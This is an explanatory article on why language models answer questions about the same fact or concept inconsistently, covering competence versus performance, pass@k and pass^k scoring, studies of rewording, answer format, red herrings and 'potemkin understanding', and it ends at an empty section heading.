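# Inconsistent application of knowledge by language models

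## What a wrong answer can and cannot tell about what a model knows

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can get a fact right in answer to one question and wrong in answer to another. It may also state a rule or method correctly and then fail to follow it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly answers that the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fails when asked which famous band first played there. One sentence in an encyclopedia would answer both questions. It is harder to tell whether the model knows the fact, because several different conditions inside a model can produce the same wrong answer.

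Writers on AI often class this behaviour as "jagged intelligence", a broader term. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the expression to a social media post of 25 July 2024 by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. Karpathy wanted a word for models that solved complex mathematical problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Within minutes the researcher Ethan Mollick pointed to a 2023 paper he had co-written about a "jagged technological frontier", and Karpathy acknowledged that the word might have come from there. The post, *Jagged Intelligence*, also lists senseless moves at tic-tac-toe and a miscount of the letter "r" in "barrier". Those failures date from 2024, and some may concern skills the models lacked. The Oasis case is narrower because the success and the failure both involve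 the same piece of knowledge.

### From training text to answer

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes lists of numbers through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them. Its parameters are the adjustable strengths of the connections in that network. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each word in its vocabulary being the next one. A separate program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Whatever the network retains is in its parameters, in a form that helped it continue text like its training text. No step in this procedure files facts under headings such as "Oasis" or "Boardwalk".

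Post-training then teaches the network to answer, follow instructions and reason, partly from people's choices between rival answers. The text that the model receives when someone uses it is called the prompt. The network's layers turn the prompt into hidden states, which are intermediate lists of numbers, and the network uses these to compute probabilities for the next word. The software draws a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this drawing, called sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers. Many models also generate text for their own use before the final answer. This text is called thinking, whether the user asks for it ("think step by step") or post-training has taught the model to produce it by default.

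### Four sources of a wrong answer

Suppose a model answers the Boardwalk question with the name of the wrong band. The fact may be missing from its parameters because the training text lacked it or the network was too small to retain it. Or the parameters may hold the fact, but the model fails to produce it in response to this question. Calderon and colleagues say that a model encodes a fact if it can reproduce the fact in at least one context that resembles its training text. Recall means producing an encoded fact in answer to a question about it.

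Unused knowledge is a different case, and it takes a larger task to see it. A model might name Oasis whenever anyone asks directly, yet write a paragraph about some other band's debut when drafting a history of the club. People also fail to use what they know. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many people say two, although they know that the Ark was Noah's, and early or smaller language models often gave the same answer.

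The remaining explanation for a wrong answer is bad luck in sampling. If the model gives the right answer, "Oasis", a probability of 70%, about three in ten sampled answers will be wrong even though the right one is the most likely.

A single accuracy score does not distinguish between these causes. Four models could each get 75 out of 100 questions right for different reasons. The first lacks 25 of the facts. The second encodes all 100 but cannot recall 25 of them from the questions as worded. The third answers every direct question correctly, but the test places each fact within a longer task, and in 25 of those tasks the model does not apply the fact. The fourth gives every correct answer a probability of 75%, so it misses different questions each time. Only further questions can tell the four models apart.

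| Source of the error | What further questions would show |
|---|---|
| The fact is missing | Wrong answers in every wording, on nearly every draw |
| The model encodes the fact but does not recall it | Right answers when the prompt resembles the training text, wrong ones to this question |
| The model recalls the fact but does not use it | Right answers to a direct question, wrong results in the larger task |
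| An unlucky draw | Mostly right answers to the very same prompt |

The distinction matters in practice because, as Calderon and colleagues point out, missing facts call for more training text or a bigger network, while failures of recall call for better post-training. Asking each question several times removes some of the luck, but not all of it. They draw eight answers to each question and count it as passed when more than half of the gradable ones are right. By that rule, the model with the 75% probabilities would pass about 89 of its 100 questions and fail the other 11 by chance alone. Real cases also don't always fit neatly into one row of the table, since a faintly encoded fact may get a low probability, which makes poor recall hard to distinguish from bad luck.

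If a model completes a passage correctly, and the passage does not give the answer away, that is decent evidence that the model's parameters hold the fact. No number of failures proves that the fact is absent, because some untried prompt might still succeed. This is why researchers are interested in looking for knowledge in the hidden states instead of waiting for the right prompt. Right answers also deserve some suspicion. The Yale Review describes a network that classified skin lesions very accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler.

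### Competence and performance

Linguists faced the same difficulty when studying people. Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Ordinary speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, but linguists do not conclude from them that the speaker doesn't know the grammar.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction between performance and competence to machines. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" knows how to conjugate "swim", whereas an English speaker who understands no Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Researchers can tell these two kinds of failure apart by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies seem to ignore gravity when they drop their toys, but they stare longer at a puppet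 show in which an object floats unsupported. Staring takes no skill with the hands, so this test shows that they had the knowledge. The same procedure can also suggest that the knowledge is missing. Researchers who suspected that only the vocal tract kept chimpanzees from learning English raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language, but he never acquired its syntax.

Firestone's machines are mostly image classifiers, and here too only some of the errors can be explained by how the machines were tested. Some networks confidently labelled a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle", but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict, so the error is weaker evidence of a deep difference from human vision than it first appears. But nine networks of the same general type stayed at or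 near chance in judging whether two shapes were the same or different, and no comparable obstacle explained their failure.

The word "knowledge" may be too human for language models, so *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and competence without it. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The paper describes several factors that can make a system's performance differ from its competence.

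The most familiar reason a model may answer wrongly despite having the relevant knowledge is a task demand, which is a requirement of a test other than the knowledge it is meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models on pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In one version, the model had to answer 1 or 2 to say which sentence was better. In the other, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences, which often showed better knowledge of grammar than its answers did. The first version also required the model to judge sentences, which is a separate skill from tracking agreement between subject and verb.

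A model can also fail at something it is able to do because it does too little computation. An experimental model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars. Its answer was "jars" when it ran few internal steps and "glow sticks" when it ran more, with the same parameters. Finally, mechanisms inside a network can interfere with one another. Small networks that had formed a general method for modular addition (adding as on a clock face) still did badly on new sums until the remains of memorised answers had faded.

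The distinction between competence and performance could be used to excuse any wrong answer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns that a supposed performance limit needs evidence of its own, or else it only protects a theory from refutation. It also notes that many cognitive scientists doubt there is an absolute gap between competence and performance even in people. The distinction is hard to apply in a dispute over letter puzzles. Models did well at analogies such as going from ABC to ABE, but worse when the experimenters shuffled the alphabet. One side concluded that the models lacked general analogical reasoning, while the other blamed the need to count letter positions, which models did badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf lean towards treating counting as separate from analogical reasoning, but people who solve the shuffled puzzle also have to keep track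 of positions. Whether that tracking is part of the competence depends on how one defines analogy, which no experiment will decide.

### What it takes to know something

Researchers long treated one correct answer as enough to say that a language model knows a fact. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) traces this to a 2019 test in which a model was said to know a fact if it correctly filled the blank in a sentence like "The capital of Germany is __". A model could pass by answering "Berlin" and then answer "Hamburg" when the sentence was reworded.

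The strictest definition of knowledge that Fierro and colleagues take from philosophy requires that a statement be true, that the model give it high confidence, and that the model believe everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed with the statement and said that platypuses have fur. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. Given these answers, the model does not know the statement by the strict definition, but it does by a looser one that requires only that a belief lead to mostly correct predictions on relevant matters.

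A 2024 survey of 105 people, mainly philosophers and computer scientists, found no agreement on whether language models know anything in practice. Among the philosophers, 54% said that they did not and 11% said that they did. Among the computer scientists, 31% said that they did not and 34% said that they did.

Calderon and colleagues use both standards under different names. A model "encodes" a fact if it succeeds once in a suitable context, but "knows" it only if it succeeds on every question about the fact, in either direction. The two standards can give very different results. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each of four questions, independently, it would almost certainly pass at least one, but it would pass all four only about 66% of the time.

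On a stricter view, a system that fails in ordinary contexts never had the knowledge or ability at all. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, argues for something close to this, though about abilities more than single facts. Suppose a machine gets 100 easy products right, such as 5 × 5, and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score is over 99%, but the one failure suggests that it memorised answers and never learned to multiply. Ullman applied the same reasoning to a story in which Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly expected Sam to believe the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave a 95% probability to Sam believing that it held chocolate.

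Ullman's argument does not depend on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, but it is less clear that the failure shows what he takes it to show. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container stories step by step and found that models often failed because they did not make the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Stating such implications explicitly removes many of the errors, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), so the models may have handled beliefs better than their answers suggested. A critic can fairly answer that nobody states these implications in ordinary life.

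Grzankowski and colleagues treat the general argument as an inference to the best explanation. A student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's has probably not learned arithmetic. But such failures only lower our confidence that the knowledge is there, and they lower it less when there is another explanation. For example, a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" receives the word in chunks rather than as individual letters, which could explain the error.

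The argument seems stronger for methods than for facts. Multiplication is supposed to work on any numbers, so a method that fails on larger ones was not multiplication. A fact about Oasis doesn't have to generalize in this way, and a model may recall it when asked in one direction but not in the other.

Inconsistency also varies between models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including patients who might have kidney disease. They then tested whether a single number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. It ranked the held-back answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. This is good evidence that strong models don't merely react to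 each wording. However, the study tested judgements about information in the prompt, and a model could be consistent in those and still fail to recall a fact it learned in training.

Whether a model knows a fact may be the wrong thing to ask if the answer has to be yes or no. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, write about people, and describe Jack, who can say at once that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H but can't come up with her name when asked who lives in 23-H. A yes or no about whether Jack believes she lives there can't explain why he answers one question and not the other. Elga and Rayo conclude that one has to list what information is available under which condition. A phone book sorted by name and one sorted by number contain the same listings, but only the one sorted by number lets a caller quickly find whose number it is. For the model, the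 entry would be that the Boardwalk fact is available from the band's name but not from the club's. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that it is hard to decide how finely to divide the conditions. If every wording had its own entry, the list would record past answers and explain very little.

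## Repeating and rewording the same question

The easiest way to check a wrong answer is to ask the question again. Researchers also reword the question, ask for the answer in another form, or add an irrelevant detail, and see whether the model still gets it right.

### Right once and right every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is right. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts are right. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then for that question:

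pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The score for a whole test is the average over its questions. With a single attempt, both scores equal ordinary accuracy.

Suppose model A is always right on 90 of 100 questions and always wrong on the other 10, while model B has a 90% chance of being right each time it answers any of them. If each question is asked four times, B gets all four attempts at a given question wrong with probability 0.1^4, or 0.01%, and all four right with probability 0.9^4, or 65.6%.

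| | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |

Extra attempts don't change A's results. Its ten failures may come from missing knowledge or from knowledge that these wordings never bring out, and repeating the questions can't show which. Only B shows an ability that it applies unevenly. Real models fall between the two. With 90% accuracy, pass^4 must be between 65.6% and 90%, and it is higher when the errors are more concentrated on the same questions.

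Guessing alone can produce a large gap between how often a question is answered correctly at least once and how often it is answered correctly every time. Someone who tosses a coin on true-or-false questions gets at least one of four attempts right about 94% of the time and all four right about 6% of the time. A high pass@k is therefore weak evidence of ability where a lucky guess is easy.

Researchers also have to estimate these scores from a limited number of answers. A common method is to draw more than k answers and average the score over every way of picking k of them. If five of six answers are right, five of the 15 ways to pick four leave out the wrong one. The estimate of pass^4 for that question is one third, although the model was right 83% of the time.

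### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test that uses pass^k as its main score. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests measure the hardest thing a model can do, and so don't measure how often it gets easy things wrong. Their test has 544 elementary prompts in 20 categories, such as counting objects, simple arithmetic and following a rule for handling symbols. In one prompt, the model is shown coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

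The team started from social media posts showing elementary mistakes by new models. It expanded these into 500 pilot prompts, sorted them into 23 narrow skills and then wrote new questions, called seeds, for each skill. Each seed had to test only one skill, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was easy to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. 321 seeds passed.

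The finished test has 136 families of four prompts. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) describes a family as one seed and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The main score, family pass^4, credits a family only if the model gets all 16 answers right, four for each prompt. Family pass@4 credits a family that the model solves at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap.

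The study tested 18 models. The top five got 96 to 98% of single attempts right and scored 100% on family pass@4, but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and scored 92.4% on family pass^4, according to Faisal. On the same measure, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Across all 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

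Some of the fall is arithmetic, because a model must get 16 answers in a row right. If Astra had a 97.8% chance of answering each prompt correctly, independently of the others, it would get through only about 70% of the families without an error. It did much better than that, so its errors must cluster in a small part of the test, equivalent to about 10 of the 136 families. Astra therefore looks more like model A than the headline suggests, in that it is dependable on all but a few families.

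The family score doesn't show whether a model's results vary between repeats of the same prompt or between different wordings. If a model always gets three of a family's four prompts right and the fourth right half the time, its accuracy is 87.5%, but its chance of getting all 16 answers right over four runs of each prompt is about 6%. If it always fails the fourth prompt, that chance is zero, and repeating the prompt would never reveal the inconsistency, because the results differ only between wordings.

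### How far to trust the gap

The scores can't serve as failure rates for everyday questions, because the team discarded every candidate seed that all five models answered correctly four times out of four. Each remaining seed had drawn at least one wrong answer from at least one model, so a model that handles 86% of these families perfectly would presumably do better on a random sample of easy questions.

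Humanity's Last Exam is a test of expert knowledge. Its makers rejected any question that a leading model could answer, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). This is partly why OpenAI's o1 scored only 8% when the exam came out in early 2025.

The rule for the First Exam was loose enough that a question could meet it by chance. If each of the five models had a 98% chance of answering a question correctly, 20 attempts between them would still produce at least one error about a third of the time. Some seeds may therefore be easy questions that one model happened to get wrong. Including them would lower the failure rate on retesting, so it works against the headline result.

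Astra and the other new models were not on the panel, so nobody chose questions because those models in particular got them wrong. But the panel had two models each from Google and Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, the selection favours OpenAI, whose models came first and second on single attempts. The ranking of companies is therefore less certain than the existence of the gap.

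It is also unclear whether people would do better. At least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, but Faisal gives their average accuracy on a single attempt as 90.8%, below that of the leading models. A person who had that accuracy on every prompt and made errors at random would get all 16 answers right in about 21% of families. People's errors probably cluster too, so the true figure could be much higher. A fair comparison would need people to answer whole families repeatedly.

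Kelly and colleagues classify 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that misjudged positions, directions or paths make up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. The test has 316 prompts that include a picture and 228 that are text only, but the prompts with a picture still produced at least about twice as many wrong answers per prompt.

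Many of these failures could come from a lack of ability. A model has to convert a picture into numbers before it can reason about it, and if that step omits which mugs are steaming, later reasoning can't recover the detail. Kelly and colleagues found that extra thinking helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols, which fits this explanation. An occasional right answer is weak evidence against it, because a model that can only narrow the count to three, four or five mugs and picks one of those numbers at random will be right at least once in four attempts about 80% of the time.

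The text-only failures are better evidence that models apply an ability unevenly, because the whole question is in a form the model handles well and more thinking helps. But they make up at most 27% of the failures.

### Changing the words or the form of the answer

Researchers have known for years that language models are sensitive to wording. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar et al., 2021) introduced ParaRel, a collection of reworded fill-in-the-blank sentences about facts. The best models then available gave the same answer to two wordings only around 60% of the time. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) reports that changing only formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, in prompts with worked examples moved one Llama 2 model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

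Newer models seem more consistent, at least with plain facts. Calderon and colleagues found that phrasing had no significant effect on recall of facts from Wikipedia. But Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* that the form of the answer can still matter a great deal. They took multiple-choice questions from six existing tests, in English and Chinese, and used four language models to screen out those that made no sense without their answer options. They then rewrote each remaining question as a true-or-false statement, a sentence with a gap and an open question. This produced 11,842 questions in four formats, with three wordings of each format.

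Liu and colleagues count a question as solved in a format if the model gets at least two of that format's three wordings right. They use the terms pass@4 and pass^4 to count formats, though other researchers use them to count attempts. Pass@4 is the share of questions that the model solves in at least one format, and pass^4 is the share that it solves in all four. Liu and colleagues call pass^4 divided by pass@4 cross-format robustness.

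Their main model was GLM4-9B, a small Chinese model. Before extra training, it solved 76.7% of the test questions in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four. The researchers then trained copies of it on separate questions. One copy was trained on every question in all four formats. Two others got 30% of the questions in all four formats and the rest only as multiple choice. The researchers picked the 30% at random for one of these copies, and for the other they chose the questions on which the original model's accuracy varied most between formats. A control copy got only multiple-choice questions, repeated enough to match the 30% copies in training volume.

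| Training of GLM4-9B | Solved in any format (pass@4) | Solved in all formats (pass^4) | Ratio | Multiple choice solved | Open questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% | 47.7% | 26.6% |
| All formats | 92.2% | 19.6% | 21.3% | 52.7% | 34.2% |
| 30%, random | 90.4% | 17.0% | 18.8% | 51.6% | 30.7% |
| 30%, most uneven | 90.2% | 17.8% | 19.7% | 51.1% | 30.7% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 14.8% | 53.2% | 26.6% |

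The control copy, which practiced only one format, became the best at multiple choice but solved no more questions in all four formats than the untrained model did. Practice in several formats raised that number, on questions that the model had not seen in training in any form. Training on other questions is unlikely to have taught the model the facts it needed for these. It probably already held some of them and got better at producing them in the form that the question required.

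The effect is real but limited. For more than 80% of questions, even the copy trained on all formats failed in at least one format. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, its accuracy on open questions rose only from 23.4 to 24.6%. Using a larger model helped more than training. The untrained GLM4-32B, a larger relative, solved 26.0% of questions in all four formats, and full training raised this to 31.1%. Full training roughly doubled Llama-3.1-8B's score, from 6.7 to 13.4%, but the untrained 70B version scored 15.3%. Choosing the most uneven questions for training had no clear advantage with Llama.

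The ratio in the table probably makes the untrained model look more erratic than it is. Random guessing would get at least two of three true-or-false wordings right for half of the questions, and GLM4-9B did so for 62.5%. Many of the questions it solved "in any format" may therefore be lucky guesses, which inflate the number it could supposedly answer.

Much of the drop from 76.7% to 12.1% comes from some formats being harder than others. The untrained model solved only 24.8% of questions in the gap-filling format, so pass^4 could not be higher than that. The actual figure of 12.1% was about half that limit, so the model also solved partly different questions in different formats.

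### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

Adding an irrelevant detail to a problem tests whether a model can use a method despite the distraction. The best-known early example is *GSM-Symbolic* by Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024). They generated new versions of school arithmetic problems and found that scores fell when they changed the numbers. In a problem about picking kiwis, they added that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Such details cut some models' accuracy by up to 65%.

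Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, ran a similar experiment with much harder material and newer models. He wrote 60 problems in graduate microeconomics, each with one verified answer and a worked solution. He kept the problems private so that models could not have trained on them. A second version of each problem included a red herring, a passage that looked relevant but changed neither the answer nor the method. The typical problem was 226 words long, and the typical red herring added 37. He gave the models each version with and without the sentence "Provide a complete explanation."

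Each problem had four versions, and 38 models answered each version five times. Another model, Grok 4.3, marked the answers against the solutions. A second model re-marked a sample of 2,750 answers and gave the same mark for 97.6% of them.

When not asked for an explanation, the models got 55.2% of the clean problems right and 43.6% of those with a red herring. When asked for one, they got 62.2% and 49.1% right. After adjusting for differences between models and problems, Akimitsu estimates that the red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points and that asking for an explanation raised it by 6.2. Asking for an explanation did not detectably reduce the red herring's effect. Of the 38 models, 37 did worse with the red herring, and the largest drop was 27.3 points.

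The models that failed were often able to use the right method. Akimitsu separately analyzed the cases where a model had solved the clean problem at least half the time, and in those cases the red herring lowered scores by 21.4 points. That figure is somewhat too high, because some models met the cutoff partly by luck. Still, most of these models had shown that they could solve the problem, so not knowing the method can't explain most of the drop.

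Repeated questioning would have missed much of this. Akimitsu ran the models at temperature zero, which makes the software take the most probable next word instead of drawing one at random. Consistency averaged between 0.86 and 0.88 with or without the red herring, on a scale where 1 means the same answer on all five runs. With the red herring, models with no thinking mode became slightly more consistent, even as their accuracy fell, while those that think by default became slightly less consistent. In the versions that asked for an explanation, the share of correct reasoning fell from 57.9 to 45.9%. The typical failure was an early mistake followed by competent work, and the final answer still followed from the reasoning about 85% of the time.

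Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. The 17 models that think by default lost 11.4 percentage points and the five with no thinking mode lost 13.9, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But this conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. The thinking models started from 66.5% and the others from 44.3%, so the thinking models lost about 17% of their correct answers and the others about 31%. The groups also differ in other ways, and five models are a small sample.

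He also reports that the red herring did the most harm on problems the models rated as easy. It lowered performance by 17.6 points in the quarter of cases they rated easiest and by 6.1 points in the quarter they rated hardest. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because the red herring could not lower performance on problems whose clean version the models had failed on every attempt. These made up 42.3% of the hardest quarter and 14.2% of the easiest. When Akimitsu removed the cases that models solved less than half the time, the trend shrank by half.

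The design doesn't show whether the passage's misleading content made the results worse or whether the extra length alone did. A third version with 37 words of obviously empty padding would help to separate the two effects.

### When a variant is the same question

These experiments depend on the researcher's judgement that the two versions are the same question, and researchers use different standards to decide. The variants in Humanity's First Exam often have different answers. A new picture with other objects in it tests the same skill, but it may be blurrier or more crowded than the first. If a model counts four mugs correctly and then miscounts eleven, the second question was harder, so the failure is weak evidence of inconsistency.

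Liu and colleagues keep the answer fixed but change what the model has to do to reach it. A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer, so the model can recognise it or find it by elimination, while an open question requires the model to produce it. People also recognise names they can't recall, and few people would call that a troubling inconsistency.

Rewriting can also damage a question. Human annotators judged that 97.8% of the rewrites kept the original meaning, but only 91.7% kept the original answer, and 90.7% could be understood without extra context. Suppose pessimistically that a rewrite that changes the answer always spoils that format of the question, and that this happens independently across the four formats. About 29% of questions would then have at least one spoiled format, and a perfect model would score about 71% on pass^4. GLM4-9B's 12.1% is so far below this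 that flawed rewrites can explain only a small part of its low score.

Similarity of wording doesn't show whether two questions have the same answer, either. Ullman's question about a transparent popcorn bag differs from the one about an opaque bag by a word or two, but has the opposite answer. Adding an irrelevant passage leaves the answer unchanged, but the model now has to filter out the irrelevant details, and exam questions rarely include a paragraph for no reason. Someone testing whether a model has learned a method could fairly treat that filtering as a task demand, but someone who wants the model to analyse a real market could not, since real problems contain plenty of irrelevant detail. Translation seems a cleaner case because it changes every word but keeps the logic, though a fact may be common in the training text of one language and rare in another.

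## Explaining a concept and then using it

Besides rewording a question, researchers can test the same knowledge through two different tasks, such as defining a concept and then using it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme, but then failed to produce text that followed it. When asked about its own words, the model correctly answered that they did not rhyme.

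### Why a definition is convincing in people

A person who can define a haiku almost certainly understands what one is. Mancoridis and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of ways people misunderstand concepts. Someone who believes that haikus have lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write them incorrectly. An exam therefore needs only enough questions to catch the mistakes people actually make. The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone.

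They also give a formal version. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that returns 1 for every text it counts as valid, such as a correct definition or a proper haiku, and 0 for every other text. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people hold. A keystone is a smallest set of texts S for which this is true:

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

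A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on everything in S but disagrees with it somewhere outside S. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades meant to pass for real settlements.

Suppose everyone believes either that a haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables or that it has lines of 5, 8 and 5. Asking a person whether one 5-7-5 poem is a haiku is then enough to tell which they believe. But a model might apply a third rule that no person uses, such as that a haiku must be 5-7-5 and mention an animal. If the test poem is about a frog, the model will pass but later reject a valid haiku about rain.

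So passing an exam seems to be weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person, unless models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. But the framework doesn't account for slips. If researchers infer f from someone's answers, one miscounted syllable makes f differ from f*, even if the person understands haikus. A single failure after a good definition therefore shows little, and the argument depends on how often models fail and on what kind of task.

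### Good definitions, poor use

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Of the 224 definitions the models gave, 94.2% were correct.

The models then had to use the concepts in three tasks. In classification, they had to identify whether an example fit the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme). In generation, they had to produce an instance that met extra conditions, and in editing, they had to change an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. The potemkin rate is the share of these answers that a model gets wrong on concepts it has defined correctly. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers double that share so that random guessing gives a rate of 1.

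| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

Because of the doubling, classification has the highest potemkin rate even though the models got more of those questions right than in the other two tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall, with about a quarter of its answers wrong in each task. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL did worst and got 62% of its answers wrong in the generation task.

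The most serious objection is that nobody measured how well people do on the same tasks. The researchers judged "qualitatively" that the tasks were not too hard, and they gave examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. But some of the tasks require much more than understanding. One required a table of payoffs for a game with three options per player, with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can gain without someone else losing) and sometimes no repeated numbers. Another required a story that showed two named biases and avoided a third. A student could define all of these terms and still fail without time and scratch paper.

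The classification questions are fairer, since the model only has to say yes or no. But 560 of the 2,030 answers concerned whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a bias such as "naive cynicism", and the correct answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists. A model that disagreed with the majority may have read an ambiguous post differently. Ambiguity is less likely to explain the failures in the literary and game theory examples.

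The researchers also considered whether a correct definition alone was too weak a test of understanding. They required models to answer some classification questions correctly too, and then checked whether they got all 10 further questions right. This helped only modestly. But getting all 10 right is a demanding standard. A model that gets each question right 90% of the time would meet it for only 35% of concepts.

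All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and only one, DeepSeek-R1, was trained to think at length before answering. It had the lowest potemkin rate in classification but tied for the highest in editing, so these results give little evidence on whether thinking closes the gap between explaining a concept and using it. Giving the same tasks to 2026 models and to people would answer both objections.

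### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that uses a concept wrongly might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or it might treat the concept differently from one use to the next. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked a model to produce either an instance or a non-instance of a concept. In a separate query, they asked the same model whether the text it had produced was an instance. The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the model's answer doesn't match what it was asked to produce.

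The score averaged 0.22 across nine models, which means that 11% of the judgements contradicted what the model had set out to write. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and OpenAI's o3-mini 0.03. The researchers conclude that the failures come from incoherent ideas of the concepts as well as mistaken ones. That conclusion doesn't fit DeepSeek-R1 well, because it got 23.5% of the classification questions wrong but almost never contradicted itself. The test also can't distinguish a confused idea from a failed attempt. When GPT-4o recognised that its lines did not rhyme, it apparently understood rhyme but had failed to produce it.

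A second automatic test produced the paper's highest figure. The researchers gave each model questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and then grade its answers in a separate query. A model that marked every answer correct would look perfectly consistent, so the researchers also had each model write slightly incorrect answers and grade those. They counted every unexpected grade as a potemkin. The average rate was 0.62, but this figure is again doubled, so 31% of the grades were unexpected.

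Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the true rate. They argue that when a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and both errors show a misunderstanding. When the model approves a bad answer, the test misses the error, so the true rate can only be higher.

In one of the paper's examples, Claude had to say how two people are related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered "third cousins", but then did not agree with its own answer. Claude clearly made an error, but it may not have misunderstood what a cousin is. In the paper's argument, every error counts as a misunderstanding, even a forgotten fact or a skipped reasoning step.

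The deliberately wrong answers cause a bigger problem. Suppose they make up half of the graded answers. A model that answers every question correctly and never rejects a right answer, but overlooks 62% of the small errors it was told to plant, would score exactly 0.62, even though it might understand every concept. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.86 on this test and only 0.09 for incoherence, which suggests that the two tests measure quite different things. The 31% is reasonable evidence of how often something goes wrong when a model answers and grades, but it is not a lower bound on how many concepts the model misunderstands, and nothing in the argument supports doubling it.

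### Answering a question the model can see is faulty

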